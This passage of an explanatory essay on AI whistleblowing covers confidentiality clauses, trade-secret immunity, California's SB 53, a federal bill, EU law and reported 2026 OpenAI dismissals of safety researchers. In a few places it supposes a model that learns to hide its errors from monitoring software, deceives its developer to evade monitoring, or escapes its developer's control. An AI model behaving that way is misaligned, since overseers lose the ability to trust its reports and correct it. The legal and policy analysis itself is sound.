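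An insider who discovered such a mistake at another company could state the kind of cause almost freely. "The company graded the model's written reasoning during training" explains why monitors may no longer be reliable, and competitors gain little from hearing of an error they already try to avoid. The terms for describing it are also public. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) lists optimisation pressure as one of four threats to readable reasoning, along with indirect effects of training, drift away from legible English, and reasoning that never becomes text. If the company had promised not to grade the reasoning, the insider could simply report that it broke its promise.

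The choice is harder if the harmful step is also valuable. Suppose that retraining a model on corrected versions of its own mistakes, as in the invented memo, improves its answers but also teaches it to conceal errors. People making a decision about that model need to know only that a late training step made it less honest. But other companies may have discovered the same step, and the know-how is also safety information for them because they can't check their own models without it. The insider could say publicly that the fault may exist elsewhere and press the company to tell other developers, without publishing the step.

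### A test that competitors could copy

With a secret test, the kind of cause can be as sensitive as the implementation. Hattingh imagines a safety test that a competitor could rebuild from one line about its premise, so no general description of how it works is harmless. An insider can describe the danger being tested for, such as help with biological weapons, but not the idea that makes the test efficient.

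Companies already report their own results this way. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reports the model's results against attempts to make it help with biological, violent and cybersecurity harms, and says that half of the prompts came from an attacking program it had not used to produce training data. Readers learn the type of danger, the result and one reason to trust it, but don't get the set of prompts.

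A test result alone is weak evidence when nobody knows what the test was, because a model can fail a badly designed test. The insider can strengthen it by saying whether managers had agreed beforehand that a failure would stop the release, whether earlier models had passed, and whether the company changed the pass mark afterwards. A published test with a similar result is better still. OpenAI described its tests of monitorability in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), so an insider worried about that subject could cite those and leave out any secret test.

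Tests also differ from training recipes because secrecy can keep them useful. If a test's questions get into training data, later models may score well because they were trained on the answers. The UK AI Security Institute warned that this kind of contamination might have inflated one of its estimates of what Astra can do without written reasoning. An insider who publishes a test's prompts as evidence of a danger could therefore ruin the test that revealed it.

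A regulator may not need the insider to describe the test. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model it brings to market. According to TNW, the report must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. The insider may therefore only have to say which evaluation the office should look at again.

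## Checking confidentiality duties that reach beyond trade secrets

The four publishable statements in the invented memo are about shortened tests, an early launch date, an overruled objection and a broken promise. None is likely to be a trade secret, but an insider who published them could still be fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

### What a typical clause forbids

A typical confidentiality clause forbids employees to disclose any non-public information about the company's technology, business, plans or staff, during the job or afterwards. It usually exempts information that becomes public through no fault of the employee and information the employee knew before joining. Other clauses require employees to return every document when they leave and to follow company policies, which the company can often change without new signatures.

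These clauses apply whether or not a competitor could use the information. Of the three questions for identifying trade secrets, only the one about whether a fact is already public still helps the insider. In the memo, only the company's promise of an outside test is public. The company's failure to hold the test is confidential, as are the other three statements.

*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research institute LawAI, suggests that some companies write such broad agreements out of caution, without meaning to silence anyone. Staff who read the agreement can't tell whether that is the case. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had gone further, making departing employees choose between signing broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms and giving up equity they had already earned. The terms would have barred them from criticising OpenAI for life, even based on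 public facts. OpenAI apologised and promised to remove the terms from future contracts.

Dismissing the employee is usually a company's easiest response to a breach of confidentiality. In most of the United States, an employer can fire someone for any reason that no law or contract forbids, so it doesn't have to prove that the information was valuable, or even that the confidentiality clause covered it.

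Suing an insider for breach of confidentiality can be difficult for the company. It can ask a court to order the insider to stop disclosing information or to pay for the loss the breach caused. But if the insider revealed a skipped safety test, most of the loss would come from customers and regulators reacting to the truth, and few companies would want to prove the size of that loss in open court. The insider could also demand the company's records of the test. Legal fees may be the greater threat to the insider, because some contracts make the losing side pay them.

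### Where the law overrides the contract

American law lets adults sign away most of their rights, but courts sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower. As LawAI points out, the agreement can still deter people, because they can't know in advance what a court will decide. Many states also forbid employers to fire people for reasons that violate a clearly established public policy, but how a court will apply that rule is about as hard to predict. The two protections are separate, so an insider might defeat the company's lawsuit and still not get the job back.

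Some written rules give more certainty. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices financial markets, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with its staff about a possible violation of securities law, expressly including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form that warned witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss them without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no case in which KBR had used the form to stop anyone from coming forward. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one of them, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 over its separation agreements.

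The rule protects reports to the SEC, not to newspapers, and only if they concern securities law. The broken promise in the memo might qualify if the company had also made it to investors, but the shortened tests alone probably wouldn't. In 2024, lawyers for OpenAI insiders relied on securities law when they wrote to the SEC that the company's nondisclosure agreements were unlawful.

California, where most leading AI companies are headquartered, has three relevant statutes. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code protects employees who report a violation of any law or regulation to the government or inside the company, and it forbids company policies that would prevent such reports. Section 232.5 of the same code bars employers from requiring silence about working conditions or punishing employees who disclose them, though it doesn't permit anyone to reveal trade secrets or "proprietary information".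 Section 12964.5 of the Government Code restricts employment and severance agreements that would stop someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including conduct the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. Employers may still protect confidential information that doesn't involve such acts.

None of these statutes fits the memo well. "The testers worked through two weekends to finish in five days" is plainly about working conditions. "The company cut its danger tests to five days" is mainly about a risk to people outside the company, and a company lawyer would call it proprietary. Section 12964.5 is part of the state's civil rights law, and its examples are harassment and discrimination, so a court might hesitate to apply it to an untested AI model.

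Federal labour law has a similar limit. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, though not supervisors, when they act together over their working conditions. In 2004 the board that enforces the Act held that it didn't protect nurses' call to a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because the nurses were worried about the patients and not about their own conditions. A warning about danger to the public could go unprotected for the same reason, although the Act may protect employees who complain together about danger to themselves.

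The largest gap is for conduct that is dangerous but legal. LawAI gives the example of a company whose tests show that a model, with a little manipulation, can give extremely effective help to someone making biological weapons. If the company releases the model anyway without violating any law or regulation, section 1102.5 doesn't protect an employee who tells the government. Newer AI whistleblower laws cover part of this gap.

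### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI has publicly justified dismissing Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni only by citing sensitive information and trust. When the news broke on October 1, 2026, the company said the three had mishandled such information "outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). OpenAI said the violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

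All three worked on safety and had spoken publicly about it in September. Balesni had posted that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so. Wang had warned about racing toward AI that improves itself.

On October 8 they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each posted an account of what the company had told them. The accounts describe three different situations.

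Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. He said that nobody told him which messages were at issue and that he received nothing in writing. Korbak and colleagues write in their letter that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during it, and that he had made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time.

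Balesni's work with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable required him to talk to outsiders. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. Huo quotes his reply: "I never shared company IP." This is the closest any published account comes to an allegation about trade secrets, and it is Balesni's interpretation of a phone call.

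Wang's account doesn't involve an outside organisation. She says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email, which the company had let her do for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked IT to remove it, but it didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

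Besides denying the Astra leak, the three write in the letter that the allegations about a shared "board-level memo" are a mistaken assumption. They say OpenAI never raised the memo with them, so they had no chance to respond.

OpenAI denied that the firings were retaliation. In an internal memo the company gave to reporters, an unnamed research leader praised the three researchers' work, agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, but didn't directly answer when asked which policies the three had broken. *OpenAI Says Three Fired Safety Researchers Got The Boot* (Welborn, 2026) quotes a further company statement from October 9,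 which said OpenAI had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter".

OpenAI's main argument was that it could not do its work without "a high degree of trust" (quoted by the Associated Press). The company didn't elaborate, but a fuller version of the argument would be that safety researchers need to see unreleased models, failed tests and records of security incidents. If managers can't rely on them to follow the rules for that material, they will probably let fewer people see it, and the company's safety work will suffer. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether a particular disclosure helped a competitor, because a later one might help one.

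The researchers replied that trust also requires clear rules. They wrote that if conduct considered normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. They asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The request seems reasonable whoever is right about the dismissals, since OpenAI itself had given METR and Redwood Research access to internal records. Altman had also publicly promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Researchers therefore needed to know which material OpenAI had approved for sharing with these organisations and who could extend that approval.

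The evidence on retaliation is mixed. The timing looks bad for OpenAI, which dismissed three outspoken safety researchers within weeks of their public posts. Two of them had also helped investigate its most embarrassing security failure. But the letter says that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slowing frontier AI development, so criticism alone doesn't explain why the company chose these three. A company can also have a genuine reason to dismiss someone and be more willing to act on it because that person is inconvenient.

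On October 22, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the staff found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, when chatting with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI regarded Signal as unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

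An employee can break a rule against unapproved apps with a message that contains nothing secret, because the rule covers how people share information. Disappearing messages also make it harder for either side to prove its case. OpenAI can't check what the researchers sent, and the researchers can no longer produce the messages to show that they were harmless. An insider who wants to be able to defend a conversation later should have it on an approved channel or ask a lawyer how to keep a lawful record of it.

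By late October OpenAI had not said publicly what the information was, which policies were involved, or who had received it other than the evaluators. Nobody outside the dispute can therefore tell whether it included a trade secret.

OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 is similar, but more is known about the document. Woo and Palazzolo reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and another researcher for alleged leaks, and that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later gave his account on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and *OpenAI 8 the right to warn* cautions that the details are known only "according to Leopold". He said he had shared a brainstorming document about safety and security with three outside researchers for comments, which he called normal practice at the time, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. By his account,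 OpenAI considered the document confidential because one line mentioned planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) by 2027 or 2028. He didn't think that was sensitive, since the company had publicly given its Superalignment team a four-year horizon and Altman often said similar things in public. If his account is correct, OpenAI fired him over a detail that competitors could largely have guessed, even though he had removed the one most useful to them.

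### Stating a fact and taking the document

An insider who remembers that the chief executive overruled an objection can say so without taking anything. Copying the email that proves it carries additional risks. Copying may break the clause about returning documents even if the insider never shows the copy to anyone, and an email thread usually contains more than the one sentence the insider needs. In the memo's case, the chief executive's reply might quote the score on the private biology test or a lawyer's advice.

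Documents make a warning much harder to deny, so courts have had to decide how much an employee may take. Two decisions from federal courts in the western United States reached different results, mainly because of how much the employees took and how well they could explain why.

Mary Cafasso, whose case the Ninth Circuit decided in *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), suspected that her employer, a defence contractor, was breaking its contracts by not disclosing new inventions to the government. After learning that the company was eliminating her job, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of files, or tens of thousands of pages. They included trade secrets, messages between the company and its lawyers, sensitive government information, and a patent application under a federal secrecy order. She later sued under the False Claims Act, the law Alderson used against Quorum, and the company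 sued her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

Cafasso argued that public policy should excuse people who copy documents to expose fraud. The judges saw some merit in this but did not decide the question, because no such exception could have covered her "vast and indiscriminate appropriation" of files. They ruled for the company on its contract claim. Cafasso said she had been short of time, but the court answered that an exception wide enough for her would make every confidentiality agreement unenforceable against an employee who later filed a lawsuit like hers. Anyone relying on an exception would have to show why taking the documents was reasonably necessary to pursue the claim.

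Charles Erhart did better in *Erhart v. BofI Holding* (2017), before a federal trial court in San Diego. Erhart, an internal auditor at the online bank BofI, had reported what he believed was unlawful conduct to federal regulators. The bank sued him for taking confidential files, some of which contained customers' information. He had emailed some material to his mother and used his girlfriend's computer.

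But Erhart could connect the documents to what he had reported. He said he had come across them in his work as an auditor and copied them because he feared the bank would destroy or alter the evidence. He said he emailed the material to his mother to keep it safe. The judge weighed the bank's interest in confidentiality against the public interest in protecting whistleblowers and allowed his defence to go to trial. The judge ruled only that the bank had not shown Erhart's conduct to be unreasonable as a matter of law, which left open whether everything he did was reasonable.

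Another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, gave a fuller list of factors in *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), where an employee had given confidential documents to her lawyers in a discrimination case. It told courts to consider how the employee obtained the documents, who received them, what they contained, why the employee handed them over, how broad the employer's privacy policy was, and whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

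| | Copying looks more reasonable | Copying looks excessive |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The employee came across the file in ordinary work | The employee searched systems that the job didn't require |
| Selection | Each file supports a particular complaint | The employee copied whole folders to sort through later |
| Content | Little beyond the relevant facts | Trade secrets, legal advice or other people's private data |
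| Need | The company might destroy the only record | An investigator could easily obtain the same record |
| Handling | One secure copy, for a lawyer or an official | Copies on several devices or with friends |

These cases help AI insiders less than the table may suggest. Cafasso and Erhart both believed that their employers were breaking the law, and they relied on the public policy of enforcing it. An insider who copies a test schedule to show that a company was careless, not that it broke the law, has a weaker argument for taking even one page. The size of the files also matters, because an AI company's internal documents can combine safety results with code and training details. One careless download could contain more technical know-how than all nine published warnings together.

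An insider can often describe a record precisely enough for someone with authority to request it, without copying anything. "The head of testing objected by email in the first week of March, and the chief executive replied the next day" gives an investigator two messages to request. The insider can write down the dates and titles from memory, although the notes may count as confidential. A description is weaker evidence than the email, and it won't help if the company has deleted the messages. An insider who has good reason to expect deletion should talk to a lawyer before copying anything, because Cafasso could not give the court a good reason for needing so much.

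## Choosing who may receive the facts that are trade secrets

Some facts that an insider leaves out of a public warning still need to reach someone who can act on them. For example, if the late training step in the invented memo taught the model to hide errors from the company's monitoring software, an investigator may need the details of that step, even though the public doesn't. American law lets an insider give a trade secret to a lawyer or a government official on certain conditions, but it offers very little protection to an insider who gives it to a safety group, a reporter or the public.

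The table describes an insider working in California in December 2026, and adds European law where that law goes further. Section 1833(b) of title 18 gives federal immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence. SB 53 is California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models.

| Recipient | Governance facts | Trade secrets | Main rule | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company channels | Yes | Yes, to colleagues entitled to see them | California's Labor Code bars retaliation for many internal reports | Fairly certain for violations of law, less so for other dangers |
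| The insider's own lawyer | Yes | Yes, in confidence, about a suspected violation of law | Section 1833(b) | Strong, but the insider may have to prove their purpose in court |
| US government bodies | Yes, though a contract may be an obstacle if the conduct was lawful | Yes, on the same conditions as for a lawyer | Section 1833(b), and SB 53 for some lawful dangers | Strong for violations, unsettled for lawful dangers |
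| Outside safety groups | With the company's permission, or at the risk of dismissal | Only with the company's permission | No immunity | Almost no protection |
| The press | At the risk of dismissal or a contract claim | Not safely in the US; in the EU, on conditions | A possible privilege in US case law; two EU directives | Weak in the US, conditional in the EU |
| The public | As for the press | As for the press | As for the press | As for the press |

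### The federal immunity

Congress created the immunity in May 2016 as part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Under the text in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, an individual who meets the conditions is not criminally or civilly liable under any federal or state trade secret law. People who warn of a danger are more likely to face a civil lawsuit than a prosecution. Theft of a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison, but a prosecutor must show that the person meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, which few people giving such a warning intend.

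The insider must disclose the secret "in confidence". A letter to an agency's whistleblower office would normally qualify, while a comment posted on the agency's public website would not.

The recipient must be a federal, state or local government official, or an attorney. Before 2016 an insider could lose the exemption by reporting to a government body without lawful authority over the violation, but the law no longer requires that authority. Foreign officials don't qualify, so an American insider who sends a training recipe to the EU's AI Office or the UK AI Security Institute can't rely on the exemption. Nonprofits such as METR don't qualify either. An insider may disclose to an official directly or indirectly, which plainly allows a lawyer to pass the secret on. An insider could argue that a nonprofit may pass it on too, but a company would certainly object to the nonprofit learning the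 secret.

The insider must also make the disclosure "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The violation only has to be suspected, so an honest mistake doesn't end the immunity. The word "solely" is harder to satisfy. If an engineer gives a lawyer the training recipe to find out whether the company deceived investors, but also wants to use it as leverage for a better severance payment, the company can argue that investigating the violation wasn't the only purpose.

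It therefore helps to connect each secret to the suspected violation. In the memo's case, the late training step might show an investigator how the model learned to hide its errors. The fact that the model sends each piece of text to 4 of its 96 subnetworks doesn't help explain that, and including it would give the company a reason to ask why the insider disclosed it.

An insider may also include a trade secret in a court filing if the filing is under seal, meaning closed to the public. Someone who sues an employer for retaliating against them for reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, again under seal. They may not otherwise disclose it without a court order.

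Employers must mention the immunity in any contract that governs confidential information, or refer in the contract to a policy on reporting violations. This applies to contracts signed or updated since May 2016 with employees, contractors or consultants. If a company leaves out the notice, it can't recover exemplary damages (extra damages meant to punish) or legal fees from that worker under the federal statute. Insiders can check for the notice by reading their own contracts.

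The immunity doesn't excuse breaking into a system to obtain the information. It also covers only liability under trade secret law, so an insider may still face claims over copied documents or confidentiality contracts.

### Having to prove it in court

An insider who qualifies for the immunity may still have to prove it in a lawsuit. In Unum Group v. Loftus, a 2016 federal case in Massachusetts, the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, a manager who had taken company documents out of the office. Loftus said he had given them to his lawyer to report unlawful conduct, and asked the judge to dismiss the trade secret claim at once.

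The judge refused. He treated the immunity as a defence that Loftus had to support with evidence, and at that stage there was none. The court did not know which documents Loftus had taken, what they contained, whether he had given all of them to the lawyer, or whether he planned to use them for anything else. Loftus had also not yet filed a lawsuit of his own over the alleged misconduct. The judge ordered him to give up the documents while the case continued.

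The decision makes sense procedurally, because a judge who rules on a motion to dismiss has little to consider beyond the company's complaint. But it defeats much of the purpose of an immunity, because someone who has to spend a year producing documents and answering questions under oath has already suffered much of the harm of being sued, even if they win. The law professor Peter Menell, whose work had helped persuade Congress to create the immunity, criticised the ruling for this reason.

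Other judges don't have to follow it. In Christian v. Lannett (2018), a federal judge in Pennsylvania did dismiss a company's federal trade secret claim early. The former employee had given documents to her lawyer during a discrimination lawsuit, under a court order to exchange evidence, so her purpose was clear from the record. An insider without a lawsuit can try to make the purpose almost as clear by giving the lawyer a dated list of each secret, the violation it relates to, and anyone else the insider has shown it to, which for most insiders should be nobody.

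### Dangers that break no law

The immunity requires a suspected violation of law, so, like section 1102.5, it doesn't cover dangers that break no law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company that misdescribes its test results and releases a model that people can manipulate into carrying out cyberattacks, causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. They consider it highly uncertain whether the company's conduct would be illegal.

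An employee who reported the results to an agency could be fired. If the report included a trade secret, such as the company's method for finding these attacks, the employee could also be sued for disclosing it. To claim immunity, the employee can say they suspected a violation, perhaps of the laws against deceiving consumers. This is more likely to work if the standard for suspicion is low. But an employee who believes the conduct is dangerous and legal cannot truthfully claim to have suspected a violation. The immunity therefore gives less protection to an employee who has read the law carefully than to one who assumes that such reckless conduct must be a crime.

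Some states protect the employee's job in this situation. LawAI points out that Illinois protects any employee who discloses information about an employer's activity if they believe in good faith that it poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. New York has a similar rule that also covers contractors, but neither state's rule gives immunity from trade secret liability.

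The gap narrows whenever lawmakers turn a safety practice into a legal duty. If the law requires a company to follow its own safety framework, an insider who reports that it didn't is reporting a violation of the law. SB 53 imposes this duty on some of the largest AI companies.

### What SB 53 adds

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

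Every employee may report a breach of these duties. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists possible breaches, including misleading statements, an unpublished transparency report, and failure to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. One kind of critical safety incident occurs when a model deceives its developer outside a test to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If the model in the memo has done that and the company has told nobody, the insider suspects a violation of California law. The federal immunity then lets them disclose the late training step to a state official, in confidence and only to report the suspected violation.

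The same reasoning may apply to the memo's broken promise. If the company promised an outside test in its published framework, and not only in a blog post, breaking that promise may violate SB 53. The insider should look up where the company made each promise.

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects these reports, and FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that SB 53 expressly preserves that protection for all employees. But section 1102.5 doesn't apply to an employer's action against someone who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. An insider who reports a violation to the state and attaches the training recipe may therefore be immune from a trade secret suit under federal law but still have a harder time challenging a dismissal. The easiest way to avoid this risk is to send the governance facts first and provide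 the secret if the official asks for it.

SB 53 goes further for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a danger even if no law has been broken. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, they may report it to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent it.

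The danger must be specific and substantial, and it must result from a "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

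The memo's statement about the biology threshold might qualify, if the insider has reasonable cause to believe that the model could help someone cause deaths on that scale. A warning about the company in Bullock and Arnold's example would probably not qualify, because tens of millions of dollars is far below a billion and a person would be directing the attacks. LawAI observes that on a literal reading, a risk of 49 deaths is not serious enough to report, and says it knows of no such threshold in other states' laws.

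Who counts as a covered employee is also unclear. The definition could cover anyone who works on information security, since theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, or it could cover only part of the safety team. It excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to attack models in tests. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. "Illusion" seems too strong, since the law does protect reports of violations, but it is a fair warning to an engineer outside the safety team who has discovered a danger that breaks no law.

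Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to its board. Disclosing a trade secret is easiest to justify through this channel, because the secret stays inside the company. However, an employee may use the channel in good faith, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" the danger exists. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fired them.

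SB 53 gives covered employees useful remedies, including a court order to stop retaliation and a rule that shifts the burden of proof to the employer. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for the companies the law covers. The law protects the report but does not ensure a response, since the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

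It is also unclear whether SB 53 protects a covered employee from a trade secret suit for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The section covers "information", which is broad enough to include trade secrets, and it would be odd if a company could sue over a report that it can't forbid by contract. But a ban on retaliation is not an immunity, the federal immunity wouldn't apply, and the law is too new for courts to have settled the question. A covered employee in this position should describe the danger and its scale to the Attorney General and withhold the technique until a lawyer has advised on it.

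### The federal bill

Congress has considered a national law with a lower threshold, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate with five colleagues from both parties. The bill would bar employers from retaliating against someone who reports a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and it covers former employees and contractors as well as current staff.

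It also covers security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced AI system. The old upload page in the memo is such a lapse, because it lets anyone reach the server that stores the model's weights. An insider could report the page to an agency without having to show that it broke any law.

The permitted recipients are regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, members and committees of Congress, and people inside the company with authority to act. No contract could waive these rights. A person who won a retaliation case would get their job back and twice their lost pay.

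The bill contains no immunity of its own from trade secret law, and it protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. If an insider gives an agency a secret technique because it is dangerous, though legal, the company could argue that the disclosure falls outside the 2016 immunity and is therefore unlawful, which would leave it unprotected by the bill too. A court might well reject this argument, because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose. A sentence extending the federal immunity to reports of substantial and specific dangers would remove the doubt.

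In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object to the bill's requirement that the company "failed" to respond appropriately. No other federal whistleblower law has this requirement, they write, and it lets an employer defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however cosmetic. They also note that the bill does not cover violations of state laws such as SB 53, or the staff of independent organisations that test models in partnership with a company.

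None of this is law yet, as far as the public record shows. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) still described the text as a proposal in August. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's. Nothing made public since then shows that the whistleblower text survived.

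Other bills are further behind. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, also has a section against retaliation. On December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet*, none of them enacted. An insider deciding what to disclose this month should assume that only the older federal protections are in force. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that, for staff of companies listed on a stock exchange, these may include the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if the disclosure concerns shareholder fraud or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission rules.

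### The companies' objection

LawAI supports laws like these, but explains why companies have reason to worry about them. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a competitor's engineer and have them "blow the whistle" on the competitor's training methods. Companies would invest less in research if rivals could get the results this way. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

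The drafters restrict who may receive the information. The federal bill protects an engineer who discloses a trade secret to the Attorney General, but not to a new employer. Bullock and Arnold note that the bill also doesn't cover disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. They found little opposition from industry in mid-2025, which suggests that companies could accept the compromise.

Letting the government receive trade secrets works only if it keeps them secret. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, so a competitor can't get them through a records request. LawAI would go further and have one federal office receive AI reports, preferably one already used to handling sensitive technical information. It thinks this might partly meet the companies' concerns, especially if employees were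 protected only when they reported to that office.

That last condition would make an insider depend on a single office to understand the report and act on it, with nowhere else to go if that office did nothing. Letting members of Congress receive reports, as the Grassley bill does, makes a leak somewhat more likely but gives the insider another chance. The companies' argument also doesn't justify routing governance facts through a secure office, since rivals can't use those facts.

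### What earlier whistleblowers did

The best evidence on how people choose recipients comes from outside AI. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers chosen at random from public lists of well-known cases. Their cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries.

Half of these people first reported inside their organisation and half outside it. By their last report, at least 83 percent had gone outside, which includes going to the press as well as the authorities. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation. Doubt that anyone would act on a report discouraged reporting in at least 40 percent of cases, about as often as fear of retaliation did.

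At least 90 percent of the people in Beri and Baker's sample knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, though not necessarily every detail, such as the exact amount of a fraud. This loosely fits the idea that a report can be useful without the most sensitive details. But Beri and Baker studied what brings people forward and deliberately set aside how offices process what they receive, so their results can't show how much secret material reached the authorities or whether officials handled it safely. The sample also favours famous cases in which the report succeeded, so it can't show which kinds of evidence fail.

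The study warns that a report may get little attention after it arrives. The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year. Critics say that only 30 to 50 people sift tips in such numbers, which means roughly 500 to 800 per person each year, or two to three every working day. An official with that workload may spend only a few minutes on a first reading. A report that opens with "The company skipped the outside test its framework promises" is more likely to be noticed than one that opens with a description of the training recipe, and it keeps the recipe out of the system until someone is ready to protect it.

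Insiders who are unsure whether their worry is justified can also get technical advice without disclosing a secret. AIWI, the nonprofit behind the Gitau analysis, runs a service called Third Opinion that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions, provided the questions reveal no confidential information. For example, an insider could ask whether grading a model's written reasoning during training usually makes that reasoning less trustworthy, without mentioning that their employer does this.

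### Telling the public

No American statute clearly allows an AI insider to publish a trade secret on the grounds that the public is in danger. Gitau and colleagues write that letting employees disclose information directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States, and the federal bill does not mention public disclosure.

The nearest thing to an American exception is in the Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, a 1995 summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. According to comment c to section 40, courts are likely to recognise a privilege to disclose a trade secret that is relevant to public health or safety, to a crime or tort, or to another matter of substantial public concern. Whether the privilege applies depends on what kind of information it is, why the person disclosed it and how they got it.

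As written, the comment covers lawful dangers as well as crimes, and it isn't limited to disclosures to officials. But a Restatement is not law until a court adopts it, and few courts have applied this comment. A judge might also reason that Congress considered the matter in 2016 and chose to protect only confidential disclosures. An insider's lawyer can use the comment in defence, but it is too uncertain to rely on when publishing a training recipe.

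European law is more generous. Article 5 of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive requires courts to dismiss a company's claim if the person disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. Because the article lists misconduct and wrongdoing separately from illegal activity, the company's conduct may not have to be illegal. The article also protects freedom of expression, including the freedom of the media. But it only blocks trade secret claims and doesn't protect anyone from being fired. National courts also decide what counts as misconduct, so rushing a safety test may or may not qualify.

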